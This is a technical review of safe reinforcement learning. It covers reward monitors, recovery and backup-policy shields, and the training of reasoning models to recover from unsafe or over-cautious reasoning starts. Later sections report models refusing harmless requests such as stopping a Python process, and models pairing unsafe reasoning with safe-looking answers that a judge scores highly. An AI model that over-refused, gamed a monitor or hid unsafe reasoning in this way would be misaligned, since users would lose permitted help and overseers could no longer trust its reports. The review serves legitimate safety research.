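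The designer first grades each basic condition from 0 to 1. In the cart-pole task, where a moving cart balances a pole, the grade for balance is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians (12°). The monitor then combines grades over time in its registers, keeping the highest grade so far for "eventually" and the lowest for "always". The learner's reward is the weighted sum of the rules' current results.

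Suppose the pole tilts by 0.05, then 0.15, then 0.02 radians. With a weight of 4, two versions of the balance rule pay as follows:

| Tilt | Grade | "Always balanced" | "Eventually always balanced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Under "always", the near miss in the second step permanently lowers the reward, even though the pole never fell. Straightening the pole doesn't raise the reward again, though tilting it further can still lower it. "Eventually always" means that from some point on, the condition holds until the end. In a finite run, this depends on the final state, so the monitor reports the latest grade. Adding "eventually" to the rule therefore lets the learner recover the lost reward.

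If the learner breaks an "always" rule outright, the monitor stops adding up the rules and gives a constant reward of zero or less at every remaining step, whatever the learner achieves on its other goals. The constant must be chosen carefully, because if it were 0 and the learner's ordinary rewards were negative, the learner could stop its losses by breaking the rule. Several of the paper's tasks deduct 1 point per step to encourage speed.

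### Yes-or-no and graded monitors compared

The paper compares its graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with the hand-written reward supplied with each task, on twelve standard simulated tasks. It measures task completion, a score at the end of each episode that is not given to the learner. The table gives the average percentage over training for each of the six tasks with continuous motion.

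| Task | Yes-or-no | Graded | Hand-written | Same rules in both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 4.8 | 94.8 | 99.1 | no |
| Cart-pole | 30.9 | 33.3 | 44.7 | yes |
| Mountain car | 37.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 | no |
| Pendulum | 45.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 | yes |
| Two-legged walker | 7.4 | 14.4 | 16.8 | yes |
| Lunar lander | 43.4 | 45.6 | 57.5 | no |

The graded monitor did better in all six comparisons, but grading isn't always the reason. In Acrobot, which has by far the largest gain, the graded monitor also rewards upward speed and gives five times as much weight to reaching the goal. Even where the two monitors' rules match, the yes-or-no conditions can be nearly impossible to meet. For example, the pendulum counts as upright only if the cosine of its angle is exactly 1, which almost never happens in continuous motion, so the yes-or-no learner received very little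 information. Cart-pole is the fairest comparison because both monitors use ordinary thresholds, and the gain there is 2.4 points.

The other six tasks take place on small grids. The graded monitor was 6 points better in one, 3 points worse in another, and within 2 points in the rest. In at least three of them, including the one where the graded monitor did worse, both monitors received the same yes-or-no inputs, so those results don't test graded conditions. According to the paper, straight-line distances often led learners into obstacles on these grids, so yes-or-no inputs were simpler.

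None of the twelve tasks measures what a learner does after a violation. The experiments support using a graded score when a designer can define a good one, but they do not test the permanent penalty.

### When a permanent penalty is right

A permanent penalty is a strong deterrent. Suppose safe driving earns 1 point per step, a violation fixes the reward at −1 from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Future rewards then total 10 points for a safe driver and −10 for one who has broken the rule, so a violation loses the driver 20 points. A driver who could return to normal after three steps would lose less than 6. If running a red light gained the driver 8 points by avoiding a wait, only the permanent penalty would prevent it.

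After the violation, though, every action leads to the same −10. The car that ran the light is now in the middle of the junction, and it gets the same reward whether it clears the junction, stops there or hits a pedestrian. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes the same problem in a system that punishes norm violations. Once a learner has broken one norm, it may receive identical punishments for its remaining options, even though one is clearly less bad.

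Legal and ethical rules often include duties that begin when someone breaks another duty, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a drone that should reach a checkpoint but may slip towards a playground. If it slips, it acquires a duty to return to its starting point and try again, which it can't learn from a reward that is constant after the slip.

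The permanent penalty also fails if the violation wasn't the learner's choice. The flight Rastgoftar shows begins outside the box, so the vehicle would have broken the rule "always stay in the box" before its first command. Every policy would then receive the same reward, and the learner would have nothing to learn from. The same applies to a car that a gust has pushed out of its lane.

A permanent penalty therefore suits cases where the harm can't be undone and the system's later actions matter little. One of the grid tasks is close to this case. A robot has to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and it can't repair the vase once it breaks. Ending the episode has the same effect in such cases. If the system can still reduce the harm or cause more of it, the reward has to keep depending on its actions.

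A designer choosing between the two kinds of penalty also has to know which states are recoverable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) notes that this requires knowing how the system moves, so its method requires the engineer to specify only the states that count as violations. Rastgoftar separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones by hand, with soft limits that the vehicle may cross and hard limits that end the run. *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly uses two conditions. It rewards a system for returning to one as soon as possible and ends the training episode if the system breaks the other on the way.

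### Penalties that end with the violation

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) repairs the "always" rule directly. Its basic reward is the change in a score for the run so far. After a violation, that score can't improve, so the change is zero and the learner gets no guidance. A second term penalizes each step in proportion to the current violation. If a car exceeds a limit by 5 m/s, then by 3, then by nothing, the score for the run stays at −5, while the added penalties are 5, 3 and 0 (times a weight). Slowing down therefore reduces the penalty, even though the run still counts as a failure.

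Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's method did well on tasks that combine reaching a target with avoiding hazards. In one continuous task, 64% of test runs satisfied the full rule, compared with none for a graded reward without their training schedule. They credit the schedule, which teaches the parts of a task before the whole. A run counts as failed after any violation, so these results don't show whether the added penalty made the learner recover.

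A penalty that stops on recovery has the same weakness as the three-step penalty at the red light, because a learner may learn that a brief violation is worthwhile. A one-time penalty at the moment of violation would fix this. If running the light gains 8 points, a penalty of 10 that recovery doesn't cancel makes it a net loss, and a further penalty for each step in the junction still gives the car a reason to clear it. Rastgoftar's reward has only the per-step penalty, since the step out of the box receives the inside reward. That is enough there because the penalty for each step outside is so large.

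Measuring recovery requires a monitor that continues after the first violation. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calls a system resilient if it satisfies its condition again within a set time and then keeps satisfying it for another set time. The second requirement rules out a vehicle that returns to the safe region but leaves again too soon. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built self-resetting monitors for robot arms. When a robot's grip becomes unstable, an ordinary monitor stays at "violated", but theirs records the violation, waits for a stated recovery condition and then starts checking again. It can therefore count repeated violations and time each one.

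Huang and colleagues applied these monitors to seven robot control models on 90 simulated household tasks. Most violations ended almost immediately. Contamination from raw food lasted much longer because it ends only when the robot cleans the object. They used the monitors only for evaluation, and suggest turning the monitors' output into training rewards as a next step.

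## Recovery policies trained on an estimated risk of failure, 2020 to 2026

Rastgoftar could compute a shield and a recovery reward because the flight equations were available. Nobody has such equations for a robot lifting a carton of milk out of a crowded fridge, so its monitor can't be derived from a verified model. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns the monitor from data instead. It estimates how likely an action is to end in failure and gives control to a separate recovery policy when the estimate is too high. Like JSCQ, it changes the objective when a monitor raises an alarm, but its alarm warns of a possible imminent failure, whereas JSCQ responds to a mismatch that has already occurred.

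### Estimating the risk

The designer only has to recognise a violation when it happens, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block. Each recorded state gets the label c = 1 if it is a violation and c = 0 otherwise. A neural network called the safety critic then estimates the risk of taking action a in state s and continuing with the system's current behaviour:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

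Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded transitions. The equation resembles the Q-learning update, but it averages over the actions the system would take next instead of assuming it takes the best one. The factor (1 − c) excludes anything after the first violation, because the episode ends there.

If γ_risk were 1, the result would be the probability of ever violating the condition. With a lower value, distant failures count for less, and a certain collision k steps away scores γ_risk to the power k. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and the alarm threshold to 0.3. A certain collision triggers the alarm from five steps away, where it scores 0.33, but not from six, where it scores 0.26. In their maze task, with values of 0.5 and 0.15, the alarm starts only two steps ahead. These two settings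 therefore determine how many steps of warning the robot gets, and the alarm comes too late if the robot needs more steps than that to stop.

The critic needs examples of failure before the robot starts learning its task. These examples don't have to show the task being completed. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the simulated robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. One of these datasets has 8,000 transitions, 455 of which contain violations.

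### Choosing between two policies

At each step, a task policy trained only on the task reward proposes an action. The robot takes that action if the estimated risk is at most the threshold. Otherwise, it takes the recovery policy's action.

Suppose the robot is moving close to a wall, with γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. The proposed action has a 25% chance of hitting the wall immediately, and if it doesn't, the next state has an estimated risk of 0.2. The risk of the action is

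$$0.8\times(0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.2)=0.32$$

This risk exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over. If it turns the robot away with no chance of an immediate collision, and the next state again has a risk of 0.2, the risk of turning away is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the proposed action had carried a 20% chance of an immediate collision, its risk would have been 0.29 and the robot would have carried it out.

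The threshold applies only to the task policy. The robot carries out the recovery action however risky it is, because the method has no other action to fall back on.

The recovery policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. In effect, its reward is the negative of a learned graded monitor's output. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions. The model-free version trains a network directly to choose actions that the critic scores as less risky. The model-based version also learns to predict how the robot moves, and searches for the sequence of 5 to 15 actions with the lowest total risk.

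### Six simulations and a surgical robot

The simulated tasks were two in open-field navigation, a maze, a second maze seen only through camera images, and two in which a gripper lifts a red block without toppling its neighbours. In one of the lifting tasks, a second arm moved through the workspace. The comparison included a learner that ignored safety and five methods that train a single policy for both safety and the task. The simplest of these five subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four use the same safety critic and the same examples of failure as Recovery RL, so comparing them with it mainly tests the effect of a separate recovery policy.

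Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method ten times per task and divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding 1 to both. They report that Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. This ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. A learner with 499 successes and no violations scores 500, and one violation halves that to 250. The underlying counts still favour Recovery RL in most tasks. The exceptions are both in block lifting. The model-free version did much worse there than the model-based one, and Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best alternative when the second arm was moving.

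The physical experiment used an arm of the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. The arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL scored about three times higher than the next best method, but the researchers ran each method only three times and compared Recovery RL only with the learner that ignores safety and one of the five single-policy methods. They published the results as graphs without exact counts.

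In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, performance fell sharply when the researchers skipped the training on recorded failures. Performance was still good when they reduced the dataset from 20,000 transitions to 1,000.

### Violations that the estimate missed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded how often the recovery policy was in control when a violation occurred:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
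|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting, moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Physical robot from images | 0% | not tested |

A high percentage means that the alarm usually went off but the recovery failed, because either the recovery policy chose bad actions or the alarm came too late. A low percentage means that the risk estimate usually stayed below the threshold until the violation. This was the case for every violation on the physical robot, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them.

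A learned estimate of failure risk is least reliable in states with few examples. These include many of the states just before a failure, because a system that works well rarely enters them. If the estimate is too low there, the system will enter those states, sometimes fail, and learn from the failures, but if it is too high, the system will stay away and never collect the data that would correct the error.

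Steering the robot into obstacles in advance helps only with the kinds of failure the designers thought of. The researchers also trained two copies of the critic and used the higher of the two estimates. This helps when the copies disagree, but they learn from the same data and can make the same mistake.

### Predictions with error margins

In February 2026, Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, proposed a different treatment of unfamiliar states. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an error margin to each prediction. The margin is narrow near recorded data and widens further away. Goodall's shield uses such models to predict how the system moves, and tests each action that the learner proposes:

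1. Predict the next state if the system takes this action, with its error margin.
2. Predict the following steps under a fixed backup policy (20 steps by default). Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with high probability.
3. Accept the action if every region lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, a set of states that the backup policy never leaves once it is there.
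4. Otherwise, use the backup policy for this step.

A state counts as recoverable if, after the learner's next action, the backup policy has at least a chosen probability of bringing the system into the invariant set in time without a violation. This is stricter than asking whether any sequence of actions would avoid failure. In an unfamiliar state the regions become large, so the test fails and the backup policy takes over. The backup policy can still recover from there, because the shield checked that it could before accepting the previous action.

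The backup policy is a linear formula, not a learned policy. It pushes the system back towards a resting point, such as an upright pole, with a force that grows with the deviation. Goodall describes the dynamics as unknown, but derived the backup policies from linearised versions of the simulators' equations. An engineer without such equations would need another way to obtain both the backup policy and its invariant set.

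The safety theorem adds up the risk that the shield accepts at each step. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, a 200-step run stays safe with a probability of at least 98%. The paper also gives the tolerance as 0.00001, but its printed bounds match 0.0001. The theorem requires the run to start inside the invariant set, the dynamics to be smooth, and the predicted states to closely follow a normal distribution. It also requires the error margins to be correct, which they are only with high probability.

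Two of these steps have weaknesses. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, every prediction from the twelfth step onwards failed the paper's test for a normal distribution, although the deviations may be small, since a test with 5,000 samples can detect slight ones. The tolerance also applies to each predicted region separately, so the chance that the true state leaves at least one of 20 regions can be up to 20 times the tolerance, and the proof doesn't account for this.

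### A shield that never let the learner act

Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training it had no violations in any of them. Violations did occur early in training, while the Gaussian process was still inaccurate, so the guarantee doesn't cover the period when a learner is most likely to need it. Two older shields also had no violations, but they were given the exact equations and ran without noise. Among the methods that were always safe, the new shield had or tied for the highest task reward in seven of the ten tasks.

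Staying safe greatly reduced reward in some tasks. In a version of cart-pole that rewards reaching a target instead of balancing the pole, the new shield earned 31 points and the better of the two older shields earned 65. A learner that limits violations only on average earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

The most difficult task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and more for hopping forward. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned exactly 1,000 points, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it. The invariant set was so small that the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable. Many of those states may well have been recoverable with a better backup policy.

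### Judging risk by the backup policy alone

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, again use a learned backup policy, but they define risk differently. RECREG estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following only the backup policy, whereas Recovery RL estimates the risk of continuing with the whole system, in which the task policy keeps proposing actions.

Suppose the backup policy would fail in 0.5% of cases after an action, while the whole system would fail in 5% because the task policy would take further risks. With a limit of 1%, RECREG accepts the action. Recovery RL would reject it if it used the same limit without discounting. Accepting it is reasonable because the shield checks again at the next step and can still switch to the backup policy.

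In RECREG, a state is recoverable after a given action if the backup policy's probability of ever causing a violation from there is below the limit. The backup policy learns by Q-learning, with a penalty for every violation. The penalty is the same however late the violation comes, so the estimate gives distant failures full weight, whereas Recovery RL discounts them. To handle rules that depend on history, the method adds the monitor's memory to the state, as the reward monitors in the previous section do.

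The method has three versions, which differ in how they obtain the risk. The first calculates it from known transition probabilities. The second estimates those probabilities by counting observed transitions. The third learns the risk directly, without a model.

### What the theorems require

Goodall and Belardinelli claim to prove that if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε, and the per-step limits sum to at most ε, then the system's risk is at most ε. The proof overlooks that a single run can be exposed to both risks. Suppose ε is 10%, with a limit of 5% for each of two steps. Suppose also that the backup policy fails immediately in 9% of cases and is safe afterwards, and that every other first action is at least as risky. The shield rejects the learner's first action, so the backup policy acts and the system fails in 9% of cases. In the other 91%, the shield may accept a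 second action with a risk of 4.9%. The total risk is 9% + 0.91 × 4.9% ≈ 13.5%. The correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the limits, which is less than 2ε. Goodall's earlier theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the system starts inside the invariant set, where the backup policy has no risk.

For the version that counts transitions, a second theorem states how often the learner must try each action in each state. Up to a constant factor, the number is

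$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

Here H is the number of steps within which an action's danger becomes apparent, ε′ is the allowed error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is wrong. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and both ε′ and δ at 0.01, the formula gives about a billion trials for every action in every state. This includes trials of the actions just before a failure, which the shield is meant to prevent. Once the shield rejects an action, that action gets no more trials unless the backup policy happens to choose it. The proof that all three versions eventually learn the best permitted policy also assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

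### Results with and without known probabilities

The clearest result comes from a small Pacman game with a required safety level of 99%, where the same method ran with all three sources of risk figures. The last row shows ordinary Q-learning with no safety method.

| Source of the risk figure | Safe episodes | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Counted transitions | 98.4% | 0.063 |
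| Learned directly | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| None | 39.6% | 0.989 |

The system was safe and successful when it used known probabilities. When it estimated them by counting transitions, it was nearly safe enough but achieved almost nothing. When it used a directly learned risk estimate, it played well but had a violation in about one episode in ten. The shield works the same way in the first three rows, so the quality of the risk estimate is the likely cause of these differences.

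Both learned versions of RECREG reached the required level in five of nine small tasks, with ten runs each. Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG met the constraint in almost all cases, which overstates the result, although several of the misses are small compared with the variation between runs. They name Recovery RL as the closest existing method but give no figures for it in their results tables.

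They also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a system that learns from images to predict what happens next. In the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Violations fell from 17.9 per 10,000 steps with DreamerV3 alone to 2.5 with RECREG added, and the game score rose slightly. An earlier shield by the same researchers did about equally well, with 2.0 violations and a somewhat lower score. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for this experiment, because a limit of 0.01 per step adds up to 270 over a game of 27,000 steps, and a probability can't exceed 1.

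### Practice at returning to safety

Qian and Mitsch warned that a learner trained behind a shield may be less safe once the shield is gone. Recovery RL's training procedure makes this likely. When the recovery policy overrides an action, the task policy's training data pair the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs away, the data link driving into the wall with moving backwards. The task policy can then learn that dangerous actions are harmless, which is true only while the recovery policy is present. Without this relabelling, the task policy doesn't learn the consequences of its proposals, and Thananjeyan and colleagues found that it rarely completed the task. They did not test the task policy without the recovery policy.

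Goodall ran the learned policy without its shield after each training update. The policy was still unsafe at the end of training, while the shielded system had no violations. A plausible explanation is that the policy gets little training in the states that the shield keeps it away from, and none in what to do after a violation. It trains without a shield inside the Gaussian process model, but only for 16 steps at a time and from states that the shielded system has visited, and each run ends at the first violation. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because a policy that maximises task reward may also take risks that it is able to avoid.

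RECREG gives every rejected action a value of 0, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it. The task policy also learns from the actions that the backup policy carries out, which gives it some indirect practice at recovering. The zero value discourages rejected actions only if ordinary rewards are never negative, as the theory assumes. In the media-streaming task, the total rewards are around −22. Unless the code shifts them, a rejected action would have a higher value than a permitted one, which would encourage the task policy to keep proposing it. The main experiments keep the shield in place after training, so they don't show how safe the task policy would be alone.

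A task policy can lack recovery skills as long as the shield stays in place, because the backup policy has them. But a learned backup policy also needs training data, and real operation provides less of it as the task policy improves and alarms become rare.

### Preventing a violation or recovering from one

In all three papers, "recovery" mostly means returning from a risky state before a violation occurs. Whether an experiment could also test recovery after a violation depends on what happens next in the simulation and what the researchers measured.

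| Experiment | After a violation | Safety measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, all tasks | episode ends | number of violations | prevention |
| Gaussian process shield, cart-pole | episode ends | probability of staying safe | prevention |
| Gaussian process shield, speed limit | episode continues | probability of staying safe | prevention |
| RECREG, small tasks | violation is permanent | probability of staying safe | prevention |
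| RECREG, driving robot | episode continues | violation rate | both, mixed together |

In the speed-limit task, the backup policy would slow down a vehicle that goes too fast. This recovery does not affect the safety measure, because one violation already makes the episode unsafe.

The driving robot comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals while staying out of hazard zones. In the simplest task, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 5.6% with DreamerV3 alone to 0.5%, while the average number of goals reached fell from 22 to 17. If the violation rate is the share of time steps spent in violation, as it appears to be, it depends on both how often the robot enters a hazard zone and how long it takes to leave. The reduction could therefore come entirely from entering hazard zones less often, without any faster recovery.

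The learned risk estimates can't guide recovery after a violation. In Recovery RL's equation, a violation (c = 1) sets the risk to 1 whatever the robot does next, and RECREG also treats a violation as permanent. Training a recovery policy to minimise this risk therefore doesn't favour leaving a hazard zone over staying in it. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave violations that aren't catastrophic to future work. For those, the estimate would have to keep distinguishing between actions after the first violation, for example by predicting how long the system will remain unsafe.

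## Language models, 2025: rewarding a return from unsafe reasoning

Learned backup policies lack training in bad states, but researchers can put a language model in such a state by writing the beginning of its reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to continue from these flawed beginnings and rewarded them for a safe and helpful final answer, a method they call RECAP.

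Peng and colleagues train reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. Such models tend to continue in the direction their reasoning began. Peng and colleagues took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from there. The share of harmful requests they handled safely fell, on average, from 58% to 37%. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already found that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's output, which may be why a model that starts badly seldom recovers. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger models had more trouble than smaller ones in recovering from short irrelevant thoughts.

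### One round of training

The training set contains 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests get a flawed start, and the maths problems get none. Training then works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers prepare the flawed starts. For a harmful request, a model with weak safety training writes five lines of reasoning, and the researchers keep one that the classifier LlamaGuard labels unsafe. For a harmless request, they use a version of the same model that they have trained to refuse too much. They cut each start to 500 words.
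2. The learner continues 16 times from the same start, finishing its reasoning and giving an answer each time.
3. A judge scores each final answer without considering the reasoning. For harmful requests, the judge is Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B, a safety classifier from IBM, and the reward is the raw number behind its verdict. For harmless requests, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for an unclear case and 1 for helping. Maths answers earn a reward if they are correct.
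4. The algorithm compares the 16 scores with each other and updates the learner.

The comparison in the last step gives each continuation an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

The update makes the tokens of a continuation more likely if the continuation's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits the size of each change. It excludes the tokens of the flawed start, so the learner is neither trained to imitate them nor penalized for them.

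Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units of each judge's scores, so the two judges don't need a common scale. It also magnifies small differences. Sixteen scores between 0.50 and 0.51 can produce advantages as large as sixteen scores between 0.1 and 0.9, even if the judge can't reliably distinguish the answers.

The algorithm skips a request if all 16 answers score 0 or all exceed a set threshold. The model can therefore learn to turn back from an unsafe start only if it already does so occasionally.

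JSCQ switched to a different reward when its monitor raised an alarm. RECAP uses the same reward for flawed and ordinary starts, so it rewards recovery only when the learner begins from a flawed start.

### A harmless request that sounds dangerous

One of Peng and colleagues' examples is the question "How to kill a python process?", meaning how to stop a running computer program. The flawed start calls the question unsafe and concludes that the model should refuse. A model trained without flawed starts continues by explaining why the request is problematic, and declines to help in its answer. The RECAP model also begins by ruling out instructions, but then considers alternatives and eventually explains how to stop the program with a task manager or a command. Under the judge's rubric, the first answer scores 0 and the second scores 1.

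Suppose that during training 4 of the 16 continuations turn back in this way and 12 refuse. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each continuation that turns back has an advantage of about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. The update makes turning back more likely. If all 16 had refused, the learner would have learned nothing from this request.

In the reasoning that Peng and colleagues print, the successful model never withdraws its claim that the question is unsafe. It still receives the full reward because the judge scores only the answer.

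### Results for two models

Peng and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They mainly compared their method with plain reinforcement learning (RL) on the same requests without flawed starts. The table shows the percentages of harmful requests handled safely, harmless requests answered, and maths problems solved, averaged over three runs.

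| Test | 8B original | 8B plain RL | 8B RECAP | 14B original | 14B plain RL | 14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, openly worded (StrongREJECT) | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with a flawed start | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Harmful, disguised (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Harmful, disguised (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
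| Harmless (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Harmless (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Maths (MATH500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The gain after a flawed start is unsurprising because RECAP trains models to recover from flawed starts, although a different model wrote the starts for the test. The gains on disguised requests are more impressive because those tests have no flawed starts. Peng and colleagues also compared three models trained to imitate example answers, and none responded safely to more than 61% of harmful requests after a flawed start.

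The results on harmless requests are less uniform. Plain RL made the 8B model refuse more of them, and RECAP brought it back to slightly above its original level. Plain RL did not have this effect on the 14B model, and RECAP improved only one of that model's two scores.

The researchers used a different judge, GPT-4o, for most of these tests, and three people also rated 250 answers. The people rated 82.0% of the plain RL answers and 92.8% of the RECAP answers as safe. The training judge, Granite-Guardian, gave almost identical figures of 81.6% and 92.8%, so the improvement is not just an artefact of that judge. On individual answers, it agreed with the human majority roughly 95% of the time (Cohen's κ of 0.80). This is good agreement, but an error rate near 5% is not small when only about 7% of the RECAP answers are still unsafe.

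Peng and colleagues also repeated the 8B model's training with Granite-Guardian's yes-or-no verdict as the reward. With RECAP, using the graded score instead of the verdict raised the share of WildJailbreak requests handled safely from 82.2% to 88.8% but lowered the share of harmless XSTest requests answered from 95.2% to 91.9%. With plain RL, the graded score made no difference on WildJailbreak and lowered the XSTest share from 89.2% to 78.0%.

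### What the flawed starts contribute

To isolate the effect of the flawed starts, Peng and colleagues compared training the 8B model with unsafe starts, with safe starts taken from good example reasoning, and with no starts. Only harmful requests received starts in this experiment.

| Starts in training | Harmful, flawed start in test | WildJailbreak | Harmless (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 96.8 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
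| None | 82.4 | 63.4 | 92.0 |
| Safe | 57.8 | 33.9 | 96.6 |

The unsafe starts raised the WildJailbreak score by 26 points but did not improve performance on harmless requests. The gain on harmless requests in the main experiment may therefore come from the over-cautious starts, which this experiment left out.

Training with safe starting reasoning gave much worse results than training with no supplied reasoning. A learner that starts with safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it never has to find a safe direction by itself. Qian and Mitsch's warning about training behind a shield applies here too.

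Flawed starts can also be too frequent. When Peng and colleagues added one to every harmful request, the model scored 80.4% on WildJailbreak, compared with 85.8% when they added one to three quarters, and it answered fewer harmless requests. They suggest that the model no longer learned to begin safe reasoning on its own. They settled on half of the requests as a compromise. But differences of a few points mean little here, because two table rows that seem to describe the same setting list scores of 79.3% and 83.7%.

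The study also recorded when the RECAP model first reconsidered its reasoning after being given a flawed start. This happened in the first quarter of the text it wrote in 31% of cases, and not until the last quarter in 12%. The model had therefore learned to object later in its reasoning as well as immediately after the supplied text.

### When the judge sees only the answer

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated RECAP training in a smaller set-up and examined the reasoning as well as the answers. They used 2,000 requests with 4 continuations each. When their 8B model continued from unsafe starts, 99.4% of its answers were safe, up from 87.9% before training. But the model wrote a sentence recognising the harm and acting on it in only 57.8% of its reasoning texts, up from 53.4%.

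Reasoning can be harmless without such a sentence, so Zhou and colleagues also counted reasoning as safe if a classifier found the whole text safe. Even so, the reasoning and the answer received different verdicts in 29% of cases. Almost every answer was safe, so nearly all of these cases combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Zhou and colleagues call this deceptive, but a mismatch alone doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

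Training against a learned monitor can raise the monitor's score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. RECAP's judge scored the model's answers, and those did improve. But in many cases a high score does not mean that the model recognises harm.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, SARA, rewards the reasoning too. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

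The two scores come from Granite-Guardian and lie between 0 and 1. N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number before the first one that recognises the harm. If both scores are 1 and the model recognises the harm after 5 of 20 sentences, the reward is 0.875. It falls to 0.625 if the model takes 15 sentences, and to 0.5 if the model never recognises the harm. The formula therefore rewards an early return more than a late one, whereas RECAP rewards both equally.

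SARA raised the share of reasoning that recognised the harm to 75.1%, while the share of safe answers fell to 97.4%. The judge that measured the 75.1% was also used in training to detect the sentence recognising the harm, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. A variant that rewarded only Granite-Guardian's score for the reasoning reached 64.2%. This smaller gain is more convincing because the judge that measured it was not used in the variant's training.

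### Starting from the model's own mistakes

RECAP uses another model to prepare its flawed starts once, but the learner's own mistakes change as it improves. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects starts from the learner during training. A monitoring model labels each token of the learner's reasoning as safe or unsafe. When two unsafe labels occur in a row, the method cuts the text at the earliest unsafe token and stores the shortened text. The learner later continues from this text and receives a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The store keeps only the latest 256 starts so that they stay current.

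In a direct test of recovery, each model had to continue from its own unsafe reasoning, which was either cut off after 50 tokens or left complete. The table gives the percentage of safe results.

| Model | Unsafe start | Plain RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 50 tokens | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| | complete | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 50 tokens | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
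| | complete | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 tokens | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| | complete | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

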